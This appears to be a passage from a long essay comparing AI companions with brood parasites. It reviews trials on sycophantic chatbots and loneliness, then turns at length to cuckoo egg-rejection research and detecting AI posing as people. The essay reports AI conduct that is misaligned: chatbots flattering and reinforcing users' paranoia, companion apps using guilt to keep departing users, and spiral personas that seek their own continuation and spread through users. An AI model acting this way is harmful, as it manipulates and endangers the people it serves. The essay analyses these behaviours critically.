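A companion might also do harm by making other people seem disappointing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

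People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The agreeable group spent just as much time with other people, but how they compared people with the chatbot seems to have changed. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, whereas the neutral group still felt clearly better understood by people.

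The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so agreeing with the user was more likely to do harm than it would be in everyday chat. The trial also had a group without AI, but the result on satisfaction compares only the two chatbots. It shows that an agreeable chatbot is worse than a neutral one, but doesn't establish that it is worse than having no chatbot.

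In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 55 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They mainly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. A company that gives users the style they pick would therefore give many of them the one that makes their social lives less satisfying.

### Two weeks without AI

Biologists can measure how much a cuckoo harms its hosts by removing its egg from some nests and leaving it in others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a similar experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a comparison, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

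The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also met more people in person, and their working hours did not change. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Their mood and general well-being did not improve. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

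This study is the best evidence that AI use leaves people with less company, but the use it covers was mostly practical, so it doesn't fit the comparison with cuckoos well. About 84 percent of participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother talks to her less, even though the chatbot hasn't exploited any social attachment.

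The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. About 26 percent of the comparison group dropped out before the last main survey, against 14 percent of the group that gave up AI for longer. And every participant had been willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, an offer that people devoted to a companion might well refuse.

### A year on Character.AI

The longest-running evidence on companion users comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship by the end and to tell them more about themselves. About a quarter of those surveyed again had stopped using them.

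People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less in-person time, and one standard deviation less in-person time was associated with about 0.14 of a standard deviation lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives the loss of well-being that the researchers trace through reduced in-person time, about 0.02 of a standard deviation, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

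The chatbot may not have caused the loss. The researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether people saw less of their friends because of the chatbot or turned to the chatbot after their friends moved away. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Folk and Dunn ran another 12-month panel to find out whether using chatbots for companionship predicts loneliness or the reverse. De Freitas notes that this panel, too, had no comparison group without AI.

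Almost two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out of the Character.AI surveys, many because they had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users were less likely to return and the unhappiest were more likely to, so the result could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction, but it can't remove every difference between the people who stayed and the people who left.

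### An app that sends users back to people

Flourish, the wellness app that never manipulated departing users in the audit of farewell messages, is the clearest candidate for mutual benefit. Its chatbot, Sunnie, holds short conversations and then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to either the app or a waiting list.

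After six weeks, the students with the app reported a more positive mood than the others, by a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell slightly faster and their sense of belonging grew slightly more. The app made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or stress. Students typically used it for 5 to 20 minutes a week, much less than many people spend with a companion in one evening.

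A waiting list provides a comparison without AI, but it favors the app because students who receive something new and expect it to help may report feeling better whatever it contains. Two of the researchers are also employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish. A third, De Freitas, advises the company, owns shares in it and led the audit in which Flourish did best. People with no stake in the app need to confirm both results.

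### Heavy and vulnerable users

An average effect close to zero could mean that a chatbot affects almost nobody, or that it helps some people and harms others. There are serious reports of both help and harm. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Other people have reportedly become delusional, violent or suicidal after forming an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

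*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the bad outcomes could happen. A user voices a suspicion, perhaps that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot, which tends to agree with users, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user becomes more confident and writes something stronger, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. Two of the researchers work in UK mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

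The researchers tested the idea by simulating 300 conversations in which one copy of an OpenAI model played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is reasonable evidence about how a chatbot responds to a paranoid user, but weak evidence about patients, since none took part.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be higher for people with psychosis, who may form firm beliefs on little evidence, and for people with social anxiety. A chatbot won't reject socially anxious users and has no needs of its own for them to negotiate. They may get immediate relief from it, but they may also come to prefer it to people and get less practice socializing.

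The trials offer only weak support for this. Fang and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effect in people with weaker social networks. Zhao and colleagues found no link between daily hours of use and the benefit of stopping, although people who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more. These results don't rule out serious harm to a few users. Even a trial with 2,000 ordinary adults is unlikely to include many people in the early stages of psychosis, and it could not detect a harm that affects one user in several thousand.

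### What people mean when they call AI parasitic

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (Sætra, 2020), published before ChatGPT existed, argues that social robots exploit human tendencies that evolved for dealing with other people. People see minds and intentions in things with very little encouragement, and some feel that their robot vacuum cleaner is upset.

Sætra argues convincingly that social machines work by exploiting people's social nature, but this leaves open whether they harm people. Sætra accepts that the machines can do this for purposes their users approve of. PARO, a robotic seal that keeps people with dementia company, would count as parasitic in this sense even if every patient were better off for having it. A cuckoo's begging call also exploits a rule that evolved for something else, but biologists call the cuckoo a parasite because of the harm it does to the warbler's brood.

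In 2025, Adele Lopez applied the idea to characters that some chatbots took on after long conversations. The characters talked about spirals and their own awakening. They encouraged users to post texts online, known as seeds and spores, that could bring out the same character in another user's chatbot. Lopez called these characters spiral personas and reserved the word "parasite" for those that did tangible harm.

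A spiral persona resembles a biological parasite in one way that Replika does not, because it copies itself with the help of the person it affects. These users post willingly, often out of concern for a being they believe is in danger, but a warbler also feeds a cuckoo willingly. Their consent matters a great deal in deciding how to respond, but much less in determining who gains and who loses.

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that spreads between people and models, and that Lopez's personas are only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. On this view, a persona can be gentle and supportive while the pattern behind it does serious damage. If that's right, users can't protect themselves by judging how kind a chatbot seems.

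By the same argument, the amount of harm should depend on how a pattern spreads. A pattern that survives through one long relationship depends on the user staying well enough to keep talking, so it should become fairly mild. Douglas puts AI romantic partners in this group. A pattern that spreads through posts depends on the user only until they have posted, so it can do more harm and still spread. A pattern that spreads by getting into the training data of future models depends on the user even less.

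Douglas made four predictions:

- Within about a year, personas should divide into distinct strains according to how they spread. If they still all looked alike in late 2026, that would count against the theory.
- Traits that help a persona spread, such as wanting to continue existing and calling for AI rights, should persist. Decorative ones, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, should change.
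- If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- Cases should become either very mild or very harmful, with fewer in between. Douglas was least sure of this one.

As of late 2026, the trials and panels on well-being can't settle the question because none of them followed personas from one user to another. Answering it would require repeating Lopez's survey and sorting the personas by how they spread and what happened to their users.

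Even then, two of the predictions would be hard to refute. Douglas allows that strains may take longer to separate if the phenomenon stays small, so finding them all alike would be only weak evidence against the theory. The mildest cases also tend to go unreported, so it is difficult to show that cases of intermediate severity have disappeared. The theory is more useful as a reason to ask whether any given companion's success depends on the user staying well.

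### Which products and uses fit

A companion counts as a parasite only if its users lose overall and someone else gains from what they lose. The closest fit is a companion that uses guilt or a staged quarrel to keep a user who wants to leave, especially if the user then has to pay to continue. The user loses time and money, and the company gains from both. But researchers have measured this loss only in minutes, among people who had just started using the chatbot, and nobody yet knows how much it adds up to over a year.

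A spiral persona that draws someone into delusion also fits the comparison with parasites, and the harm to the user can be far worse. But the company may gain little or nothing, and the main beneficiary is the pattern that spreads.

On present evidence, a warm general-purpose chatbot is closer to commensalism than to parasitism. Its maker gains a more attached customer, while the average user's health stays about the same. Using ChatGPT for recipes and work seems to leave people with a little less human company. That loss is real, but it comes from convenience, as it could with television, and not from any appeal to attachment.

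Mutual benefit is most plausible where a companion fills time that would otherwise be lonely, or where it encourages people to connect with each other, as Flourish is designed to do. The same product can help some users and harm others. Replika may have saved the lives of some of those 30 students, while another user may be neglecting their friends for it.

In nearly all these cases the company gains. It earns the same subscription from a widower who has no one else to talk to as from a student who has stopped answering friends' messages. A common cuckoo can't grow up in a warbler's nest without the warblers losing their brood, but a company can profit from a companion that benefits its users. We therefore can't tell from the company's profit or its users' loyalty whether the companion harms them.

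## When rejecting a suspected intruder pays

A reed warbler with an odd-looking egg in its nest can make two mistakes. It can keep a cuckoo's egg and lose its whole brood, or it can throw out an egg of its own. People who suspect that an AI companion is manipulating them, or that a new online friend is a machine, can make the same two mistakes. They might keep an intruder, or they might reject a harmless companion that is doing them good or a friend who is a person. Whether to act on a suspicion depends on how much harm each mistake does and how common intruders are.

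### The break-even rate

Suppose a fraction p of nests hold a parasite's egg. In those nests, hosts that try to reject it raise b more young, on average, than hosts that do nothing. In all the other nests, hosts that are ready to reject raise c fewer young, because they sometimes throw out an egg of their own. Rejecting therefore pays when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

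The break-even rate of parasitism is c / (b + c). If rejecting saves 1.5 young in a parasitized nest (b) and loses 0.5 in an unparasitized one (c), that rate is 0.5 / 2, or 25 percent. When cuckoos parasitize 6 percent of nests, a host that rejects gains 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.09 young per nest and loses 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47. It ends up 0.38 young worse off than a host that accepts, even though accepting occasionally means losing the whole brood. When cuckoos parasitize 30 percent, a host that rejects gains 0.45 and loses 0.35, so it ends up 0.10 ahead.

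How common parasitism must be before a host should reject depends only on the ratio of c, the loss from a mistaken rejection, to b, the gain from a correct one. If c is zero, the host should reject however rare the parasite is. If c equals b, it should not reject until half of all nests are parasitized.

### The arithmetic for reed warblers

Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik worked out these quantities for reed warblers in 1996. For mimetic eggs, which closely resemble the host's own, they put the break-even rate at 19 to 41 percent.

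The lower figure comes from a nest of four eggs, one of which the cuckoo has taken. A pair that accepts the cuckoo's egg raises none of its own young. A pair that tries to reject a mimetic egg picks the wrong one 30 percent of the time, which leaves the cuckoo in place and saves none of its young. The other 70 percent of the time, it picks the right egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. The average benefit of trying to reject, b, is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 young.

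In a nest without a cuckoo's egg, a pair that accepts keeps all four eggs. Davies assumes that a rejecting pair would make a mistake 30 percent of the time and lose 1.2 eggs each time, which leaves about 3.6 on average. So c is about 0.4, and the break-even rate is 0.4 / 2.15, or 19 percent.

At Wicken Fen, the Cambridgeshire marsh where Davies works, cuckoos parasitized 22 percent of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 9 percent in 1986. The average for Britain was 6 percent. These rates are mostly below the break-even point for rejecting eggs, and the warblers mostly accepted foreign eggs, keeping 97 percent of model eggs that resembled their own and 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs.

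The weak point is the estimate of c. The researchers observed how often warblers picked the wrong egg in nests with a foreign egg, but assumed the same error rate in nests without one. A bird whose four eggs are all its own may have little reason to throw any out. If warblers made mistakes in 3 percent of such nests instead of 30, c would fall to about 0.04 and the break-even rate to 2 percent, so British reed warblers would do better to reject.

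### How often hosts throw out their own eggs

The dispute over whether hosts have good reason to accept parasites is therefore largely about how often hosts make recognition errors. If errors are common, acceptance can be an evolutionary equilibrium, because rejecting would harm hosts more than accepting does. If errors are rare, acceptance looks more like evolutionary lag, in which rejection would help hosts but has not yet had time to evolve.

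In *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues make the main case that hosts rarely reject their own eggs by mistake. They marked the eggs in unparasitized nests of seven European species, checked the nests daily and counted the cases in which a single egg disappeared. They treated every such loss as a recognition error, although eggs also roll out of nests and predators sometimes take just one, so their figures are upper limits on the error rate.

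Eggs disappeared from about 7 percent of the nests of reed warblers and great reed warblers, and from fewer than 1 percent of the other species' nests. These losses put the break-even rate of parasitism between zero and 1.2 percent for most species. In seven of the eight populations, cuckoos parasitized nests at or above the break-even rate, so rejecting suspected cuckoo eggs should have benefited the hosts.

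The exception was a population of reed warblers in Spain, the same species that Davies studies. Cuckoos parasitized 2 percent of their nests, and the break-even rate was between 2.9 and 23.3 percent. The rate depends on how many of the birds could reject, because if only a few could, those few must have made all the errors. So Davies may be right about reed warblers but not about hosts in general.

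Stokke and colleagues also assumed that rejecting hosts always remove the parasite's egg. That is reasonable when the egg looks nothing like the host's own eggs, but too optimistic when it closely resembles them. A host that often fails to remove the right egg saves fewer young by trying, which raises the break-even rate of parasitism.

Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, were more sympathetic to the equilibrium explanation after studying great reed warblers in central Japan for three seasons. They too saw very few errors. In one unparasitized nest, a warbler had buried one of its own eggs that was slightly darker than the rest, and Nakamura had seen another such case in 1987. From the numbers of missing eggs and deserted nests, they calculated that warblers mistakenly ejected eggs from fewer than 14 percent of nests and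 mistakenly deserted fewer than 5 percent.

They then asked how often a warbler would have to make mistakes for accepting to be the better choice. With four eggs in the nest and a parasitism rate of 20 percent, the error rate would have to be 43 percent, far higher than anyone has observed. At a parasitism rate of 1 to 5 percent, an error rate of 3 to 14 percent would be enough. Cuckoos parasitized between 8 and 22 percent of nests at the study site, depending on the year, but Lotem and colleagues think the rate across the region was probably between 1 and 6 percent. The warblers should therefore reject at the local rate, but neither choice is clearly better at the regional rate.

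They also pointed out a problem with every count of missing eggs. Experienced birds know their own eggs and make few mistakes, but birds that don't know them well may avoid mistakes by not trying to reject anything. A low error rate could therefore come from either skill or caution, and the researchers found no way to make a cautious bird try to reject an egg. In their population, younger females laid more variable clutches on average and accepted more foreign eggs, as this argument would predict. But among the later breeders, who tended to be young, those that accepted foreign eggs had less variable clutches than those that rejected them, which the researchers called puzzling.

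Other hosts seem to lose almost nothing by rejecting suspicious eggs. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2016), in *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula*, put model eggs in 104 blackbird nests. The blackbirds ejected 80 to 100 percent of the models that looked like another species' eggs, with no recognition errors and no broken eggs. With c close to zero, rejection is worthwhile however rare parasitism is. That would explain why blackbirds still reject so readily although cuckoos now hardly ever lay in their nests. But when the model looked like another blackbird's egg, fewer than 13 percent ejected it.

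My reading of this evidence would put recognition errors somewhere between the two camps.

 They do happen, but they are rare enough to matter only where the parasite's egg is a close match and parasitism is uncommon.

### Pecking at an egg and keeping it

A host may recognize a foreign egg and still keep it. In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) put speckled white model eggs into reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen and at sites where cuckoos rarely or never parasitized the warblers. At two of those sites, Llangorse Lake in Wales and Pannel Valley in England, some birds gripped the reeds and hammered at the model up to 100 times in half an hour. They had plainly recognized it, yet they were no more likely to reject it than to keep it. At Wicken Fen, birds that pecked at the egg then rejected it.

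The models were solid, so some birds may have failed to break them. The warblers at Llangorse did reject real eggs that Lindholm had painted brown more often than they rejected the models. But the models were just as hard at Wicken Fen, so the birds there seem to have been willing to work harder.

Lindholm also calculated that a bird at a safe site can do better by accepting a suspicious egg. If cuckoos parasitize 1 percent of nests and their eggs are good matches, a warbler should accept if it would otherwise wrongly reject one of its own eggs in more than about one nest in 200. Even a very careful bird might make that mistake more often.

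Hosts may also accept an egg because they are unsure whether it is foreign. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that these warblers accepted every egg from another member of their species, even before they had laid any of their own. They may have been cautious, or they may equally have noticed nothing wrong.

### Adjusting the acceptance threshold

Host and parasite eggs both vary a little in appearance, and when the parasite's eggs closely match the host's, the two ranges overlap. A host with a strict acceptance threshold, which rejects eggs that look only slightly different, will catch more parasites but lose more of its own eggs. A lenient threshold has the opposite effect. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) explain in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* that no threshold avoids both mistakes while the ranges overlap,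 but that a host can do better by becoming stricter when the risk of parasitism is high.

Reed warblers at Wicken Fen rejected mimetic model eggs more often after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at their nest. In 1985 and 1986, they rejected 1 of 25 eggs when researchers only added the egg, and 9 of 23 (39 percent) when researchers showed them the cuckoo first. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies 2013) gives these counts, though Davies had earlier reported the second rate as 56 percent. Even a warbler that has seen a cuckoo can't be certain its nest contains a foreign egg, because cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying in it.

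The same sight had no detectable effect at Wicken Fen in 1997 or 2012, when cuckoos were much scarcer. It had none at Llangorse or Pannel Valley either. At Llangorse, Lindholm also set up a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for several hours a day and played cuckoo calls, but the warblers rejected no more eggs than before.

Some of these samples were small, and the birds may not have found the stuffed cuckoo convincing. But they also have reason to ignore a cuckoo when parasitism is rare. Suppose a warbler is ten times as likely to see a cuckoo at a parasitized nest as at an unparasitized one. If cuckoos parasitize 22 percent of nests, a sighting raises the chance of a foreign egg to 74 percent. If they parasitize 1 percent, it raises the chance to only 9 percent, still below Davies's break-even rate.

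A foreign egg can serve as a warning. Great reed warblers usually accept a foreign egg that nearly matches their own. Hauber, Moskát and Bán found in *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs* that the warblers rejected such eggs more often if an obviously foreign egg had just been in the nest. The warblers made this change within a single round of egg laying.

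Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, found the same in American robins, only some of which reject a deep blue egg. After a day with a speckled, cowbird-like egg, 18 of 23 robins rejected the blue one, compared with 9 of 20 after a day with an egg that resembled their own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, report that the grey bushchat, a host in China, also adjusts its rejection after encountering a foreign egg.

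### A harmless bird that looks like a parasite

Warnings can be wrong. The cuckoo finch parasitizes the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, and the female cuckoo finch closely resembles the female southern red bishop, a common, harmless weaver. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) showed each of 51 prinia pairs in Zambia a preserved bird, then swapped one of the pair's eggs for another prinia's.

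About 58 percent of prinia pairs rejected an egg after seeing a female cuckoo finch, compared with 62.5 percent after seeing a female bishop and 39 percent after seeing a male bishop, which looks quite different. In 2 of the 16 nests where they had seen the female bishop, the prinias threw out one of their own eggs and kept the foreign one.

Most birds near a prinia's nest that look like cuckoo finches are probably harmless weavers, since bird surveys in southern Africa record the weavers at least ten times as often. Reacting to all of them may still benefit the prinias despite many false alarms, because cuckoo finches try to parasitize at least 19 percent of nests at the site, and their chicks usually outcompete the whole brood.

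### Eggs with signatures

Hosts can also reduce the overlap in appearance between their own eggs and the parasite's. Some have evolved egg signatures, which are colors and markings that differ between females but stay the same throughout each female's life. Depending on the female, fork-tailed drongo eggs may be white or reddish-brown, and plain, speckled or blotched.

African cuckoos lay eggs across the same range of colors and patterns, and their eggs match drongo eggs extremely well. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a statistical program to sort eggs by species from their color and pattern, and it was right only about two-thirds of the time. But a drongo only has to decide whether an egg is its own, not whether it is a cuckoo's, so it can reject a speckled cuckoo egg in a nest of plain ones.

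Researchers swapped eggs between drongo nests 114 times, usually choosing a close match to make the task hard. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs, and in six trials they lost one of their own. The researchers estimated from these results that drongos would reject 93.7 percent of real cuckoo eggs. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg, the figure would be 35.9 percent.

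The estimate uses only 28 cuckoo eggs and pairs cuckoos with nests at random. A cuckoo that could seek out nests with matching eggs would do better. Still, the gap between 94 and 36 percent is so wide that signatures must account for much of the drongos' success. With 94 percent of her eggs rejected and predators taking most nests, a female cuckoo would produce about one surviving chick every four years.

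Signatures can also reduce a host's need to tell eggs apart. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three host species of the cuckoo finch. The species with the most varied eggs was the least discriminating, and the species with the least varied eggs was the most.

### How common manipulation is

A person needs a rough estimate of p to use the break-even rule. The best evidence for companion apps is De Freitas and colleagues' audit of replies to goodbyes, which found an average of 31 percent.

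The rate of manipulation by apps depends on what one counts, whereas a nest either holds a cuckoo's egg or doesn't. Five of the six apps manipulated at least some departing users. The share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply was much lower, and the share of all messages that were manipulative must be lower still, because most messages don't follow a goodbye. Someone choosing an app needs to know how many apps manipulate users, while someone judging a particular reply to a goodbye needs to know how often such replies are manipulative.

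There is no comparable figure for general assistants. A product that people use mainly for work and recipes is probably less emotionally manipulative, but this is a guess.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 5 percent of an assistant's replies to a user's goodbye are manipulative, and the user, or a program that screens their messages, flags 90 percent of the manipulative replies and 10 percent of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 replies, the user or program would correctly flag 45 of the 50 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 innocent ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged replies, or about 32 percent, would be manipulative.

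The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to the apps in the audit. The 5 percent in the top row is an assumption.

| Product | Share of goodbyes that meet manipulation | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical assistant | 5% | 32% |
| Chai | 13.5% | 58% |
| Average of the six companion apps | 31% | 80% |
| PolyBuzz | 59% | 93% |

A user should therefore interpret the same words differently depending on the app. "Leaving already?" is probably a tactic on PolyBuzz, but it may be a clumsy pleasantry from an assistant. Similarly, the stuffed cuckoo was worth responding to only where cuckoos were common.

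An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. After the alarm, p in the break-even rule becomes 32 percent. If heeding a true alarm does three times as much good as heeding a false one does harm, the break-even rate is 25 percent and the user should act. If the good and harm are equal, the break-even rate is 50 percent and the user should ignore the alarm.

The great reed warblers' behavior also suggests that someone whose AI companion has just role-played grabbing their arm has good reason to look harder at its milder messages, including the hint that it has one more thing to tell them. De Freitas's experiments can't show whether people do become stricter in this way, because each participant saw only one reply.

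### What a false alarm costs a person

How much harm a false alarm does depends mostly on how the person responds. A user who closes an app without answering its plea loses almost nothing if the plea was innocent, since software doesn't need a goodbye. Like the blackbird, the user can therefore do this every time, however rare manipulative pleas are.

Deleting the app is different because the harm from a mistake depends on the user. A student who gives up Flourish by mistake loses a modest lift in mood. Someone who has no one else to talk to in the evenings may lose their main relief from loneliness. For the Replika users who said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide, deleting it by mistake could be far worse. The same suspicion can therefore be enough reason for one person to delete a companion but not for another.

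Wrongly suspecting a real person does even more harm, some of it to that person. A man who writes stiffly in his third language, or uses a translation program, may look like a machine to a woman he has met online. If she stops replying, both of them lose. A host's c includes only its own losses, because harm to its neighbors doesn't reduce its own reproductive success. People have reason to count the other person's loss as well, which raises the break-even rate for cutting someone off.

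Asking a question, such as whether a friend will join a video call, takes little effort from either person, so it makes sense on much weaker suspicion than ending the friendship does.

### AI that passes for a person

The closest human counterpart to a mimetic egg is an AI system that poses as a person, unlike Replika and Character.AI, which are openly AI. People are poor at spotting such a system by its conversation. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported in 2025, judges held two five-minute text chats at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then had to pick the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a humanlike character, judges picked it as the person 73 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

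In this setting, a judge who rejected whichever partner they thought was GPT-4.5 would have turned away the real person nearly three times out of four. Weeks of conversation would give a machine more chances to slip up than five minutes did. But the judges knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who thinks they are falling in love usually has no such warning and isn't looking for a machine. Current models are also considerably better than GPT-4.5.

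People may also be watching for the wrong kind of difference. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe thrushes that reject eggs browner than their own but tolerate eggs that differ just as much toward blue-green. A person who expects a machine to sound cold and mechanical could overlook one that is unusually warm and attentive.

This matters most in romance fraud, in which someone builds an online relationship under a false identity and then asks for money. AI can write the messages, which lets one fraudster court many more people. But spotting the AI would not show whether a relationship is fraudulent, because some fraudsters write their own messages and some honest people use AI to polish theirs.

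A request for money is a better cue, because few honest people make one before a first meeting. Suppose that 5 percent of new online admirers are fraudsters, that 90 percent of those ask for money before meeting, and that 1 percent of honest admirers do. Then 83 percent of the admirers who asked for money would be fraudsters, compared with 32 percent when the false-alarm rate was 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much more a person can gain by watching for a cue that honest people seldom give than by being more suspicious in general.

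### Proof of identity as a signature

Like a drongo, a person often doesn't need to know what an intruder is. A father who gets a desperate message from his daughter's account has to work out whether she wrote it, not whether a machine did.

A human signature has to be something that an observer can't reproduce. A person's writing style, voice and face differ from other people's and stay fairly constant, but an AI system can study samples of them and copy that particular person, whereas a cuckoo lays the same type of egg in every nest. A code word that the family agreed on in person will work if nobody has typed it into a chat, and so will hanging up and calling the daughter's usual number.

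A more formal version uses cryptography. The daughter's phone holds a secret key, and her father's phone holds the matching public key. His phone sends a fresh random number, hers signs it with the secret key, and his checks the signature with the public key. A forger without the secret key can't answer a new challenge, even after watching a thousand earlier exchanges, but a thief who has her unlocked phone can.

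All of these methods require the two people to have set something up beforehand. A drongo knows its own eggs, but a person who hears from a stranger has nothing to compare the stranger with. Someone else, such as a mutual friend or a dating service that has checked the stranger's passport, then has to vouch for them. A service could also confirm only that an account belongs to a real, unique person, without revealing who. That would make it harder for one fraudster to run a thousand accounts, but it would shut out honest people who lack the documents. The owner of a verified account could also still let an AI talk for them.

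Proof of identity also doesn't show what someone wants. A fraudster can have a valid passport. An AI companion that is clearly labeled as one would pass an identity check, and its users can stay attached to it even though they know what it is.

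## Why hosts that reject eggs still feed the chick

Hosts that throw out strange eggs but feed strange chicks seem to keep rejecting eggs even after their own hatch. Oriental reed warblers rejected 14 of 17 model eggs during the nestling period, about the same rate as during incubation, according to *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage*. They evidently treat a strange chick differently from a strange egg. The best-known explanation starts with how hosts learn what their own eggs look like.

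### How hosts learn their own eggs

Lotem and colleagues tested this learning by controlling which eggs great reed warblers saw. Soon after a female laid each egg, they swapped it for one painted dark brown, until she had a clutch of four brown eggs. Four of the 19 females that bred early in the season, when breeders tend to be older, were willing to incubate the brown eggs, compared with 8 of the 17 that bred in mid-season, when more breeders are young.

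The team then gave each of these 12 females one of her own eggs back. Three of the four early breeders threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours, presumably because they remembered their eggs from an earlier year. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders did the same. But when other mid-season breeders laid normally and found a single brown egg in the finished clutch, 12 of 13 rejected it. Young birds could reject a brown egg, but did so more reliably if they had seen their own eggs.

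Experience in one nest also seemed to help females reject foreign eggs in the next. In mid-season, 22 of 32 females rejected a light brown egg in their first nest. Other females incubated their own eggs for six days before researchers removed the clutch, and 20 of 22 rejected a light brown egg when they nested again.

None of the young females that had incubated only brown eggs rejected their own egg when it was returned, though we would expect them to if they simply learned whatever eggs they first saw. They may have glimpsed their own eggs before the swap, or they may have an inborn preference for eggs that look roughly right. Either way, the experiment did not produce misimprinting, in which a host learns the parasite's egg or chick as its own.

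*Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* (Moskát, Bán and Hauber, 2014) compared great reed warblers of known age in Hungary, where cuckoos parasitize about 64 percent of their nests. The researchers put a foreign egg in each nest before the female started laying and another of the same type once she had five eggs. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted both eggs. The 11 older females rejected more, and four of them accepted the first egg but ejected the second.

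That fits the idea that hosts learn what their own eggs look like and keep refining that knowledge, but eight young birds are a small sample. Older birds have also had more time to see cuckoos, which might make them more likely to reject eggs. Moskát and colleagues acknowledge that several studies of other hosts found no effect of age.

Some hosts also recognize foreign eggs before they have any of their own to compare them with. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that warblers that had not yet laid that season rejected every egg that looked nothing like theirs and 83 percent of the poor matches. They may have remembered earlier clutches or been born with a rough idea of what their eggs look like. Learning therefore seems to improve recognition in some hosts but not fully explain it.

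### Why learning works for eggs and fails for chicks

In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), Arnon Lotem used this kind of learning to explain why hosts accept cuckoo chicks. A host whose first clutch contains a cuckoo's egg still sees several eggs of its own, but if a cuckoo hatches in its first brood, the host sees only the cuckoo, because the chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. If the host learns what its young look like from that brood, it will later reject its own chicks.

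A simplified version of the model compares two hosts. One never rejects a chick. The other learns from its first brood and afterwards rejects any chick that looks different. Suppose that:

- a fraction p of broods contain a cuckoo chick,
- the host has k more broods after its first,
- a brood of the host's own young is worth 1, and
- rejecting a cuckoo chick saves a fraction r of that, mainly because the host can nest again sooner.

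With probability 1 − p, the host's first brood is its own and it learns correctly. It will then meet a cuckoo chick in a fraction p of its k later broods and save r each time. The average gain from learning is therefore (1 − p) × k × p × r.

With probability p, the first brood is a cuckoo and the host misimprints. It accepts later cuckoos, so in those broods it does no worse than the host that never rejects. But it rejects its own young in the remaining fraction, 1 − p, of its k later broods and loses 1 each time. It can't recover by nesting again, because it would reject the replacement brood too. The average loss is therefore p × k × (1 − p).

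Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in the host's lifetime success:

k·p(1 − p)(r − 1)

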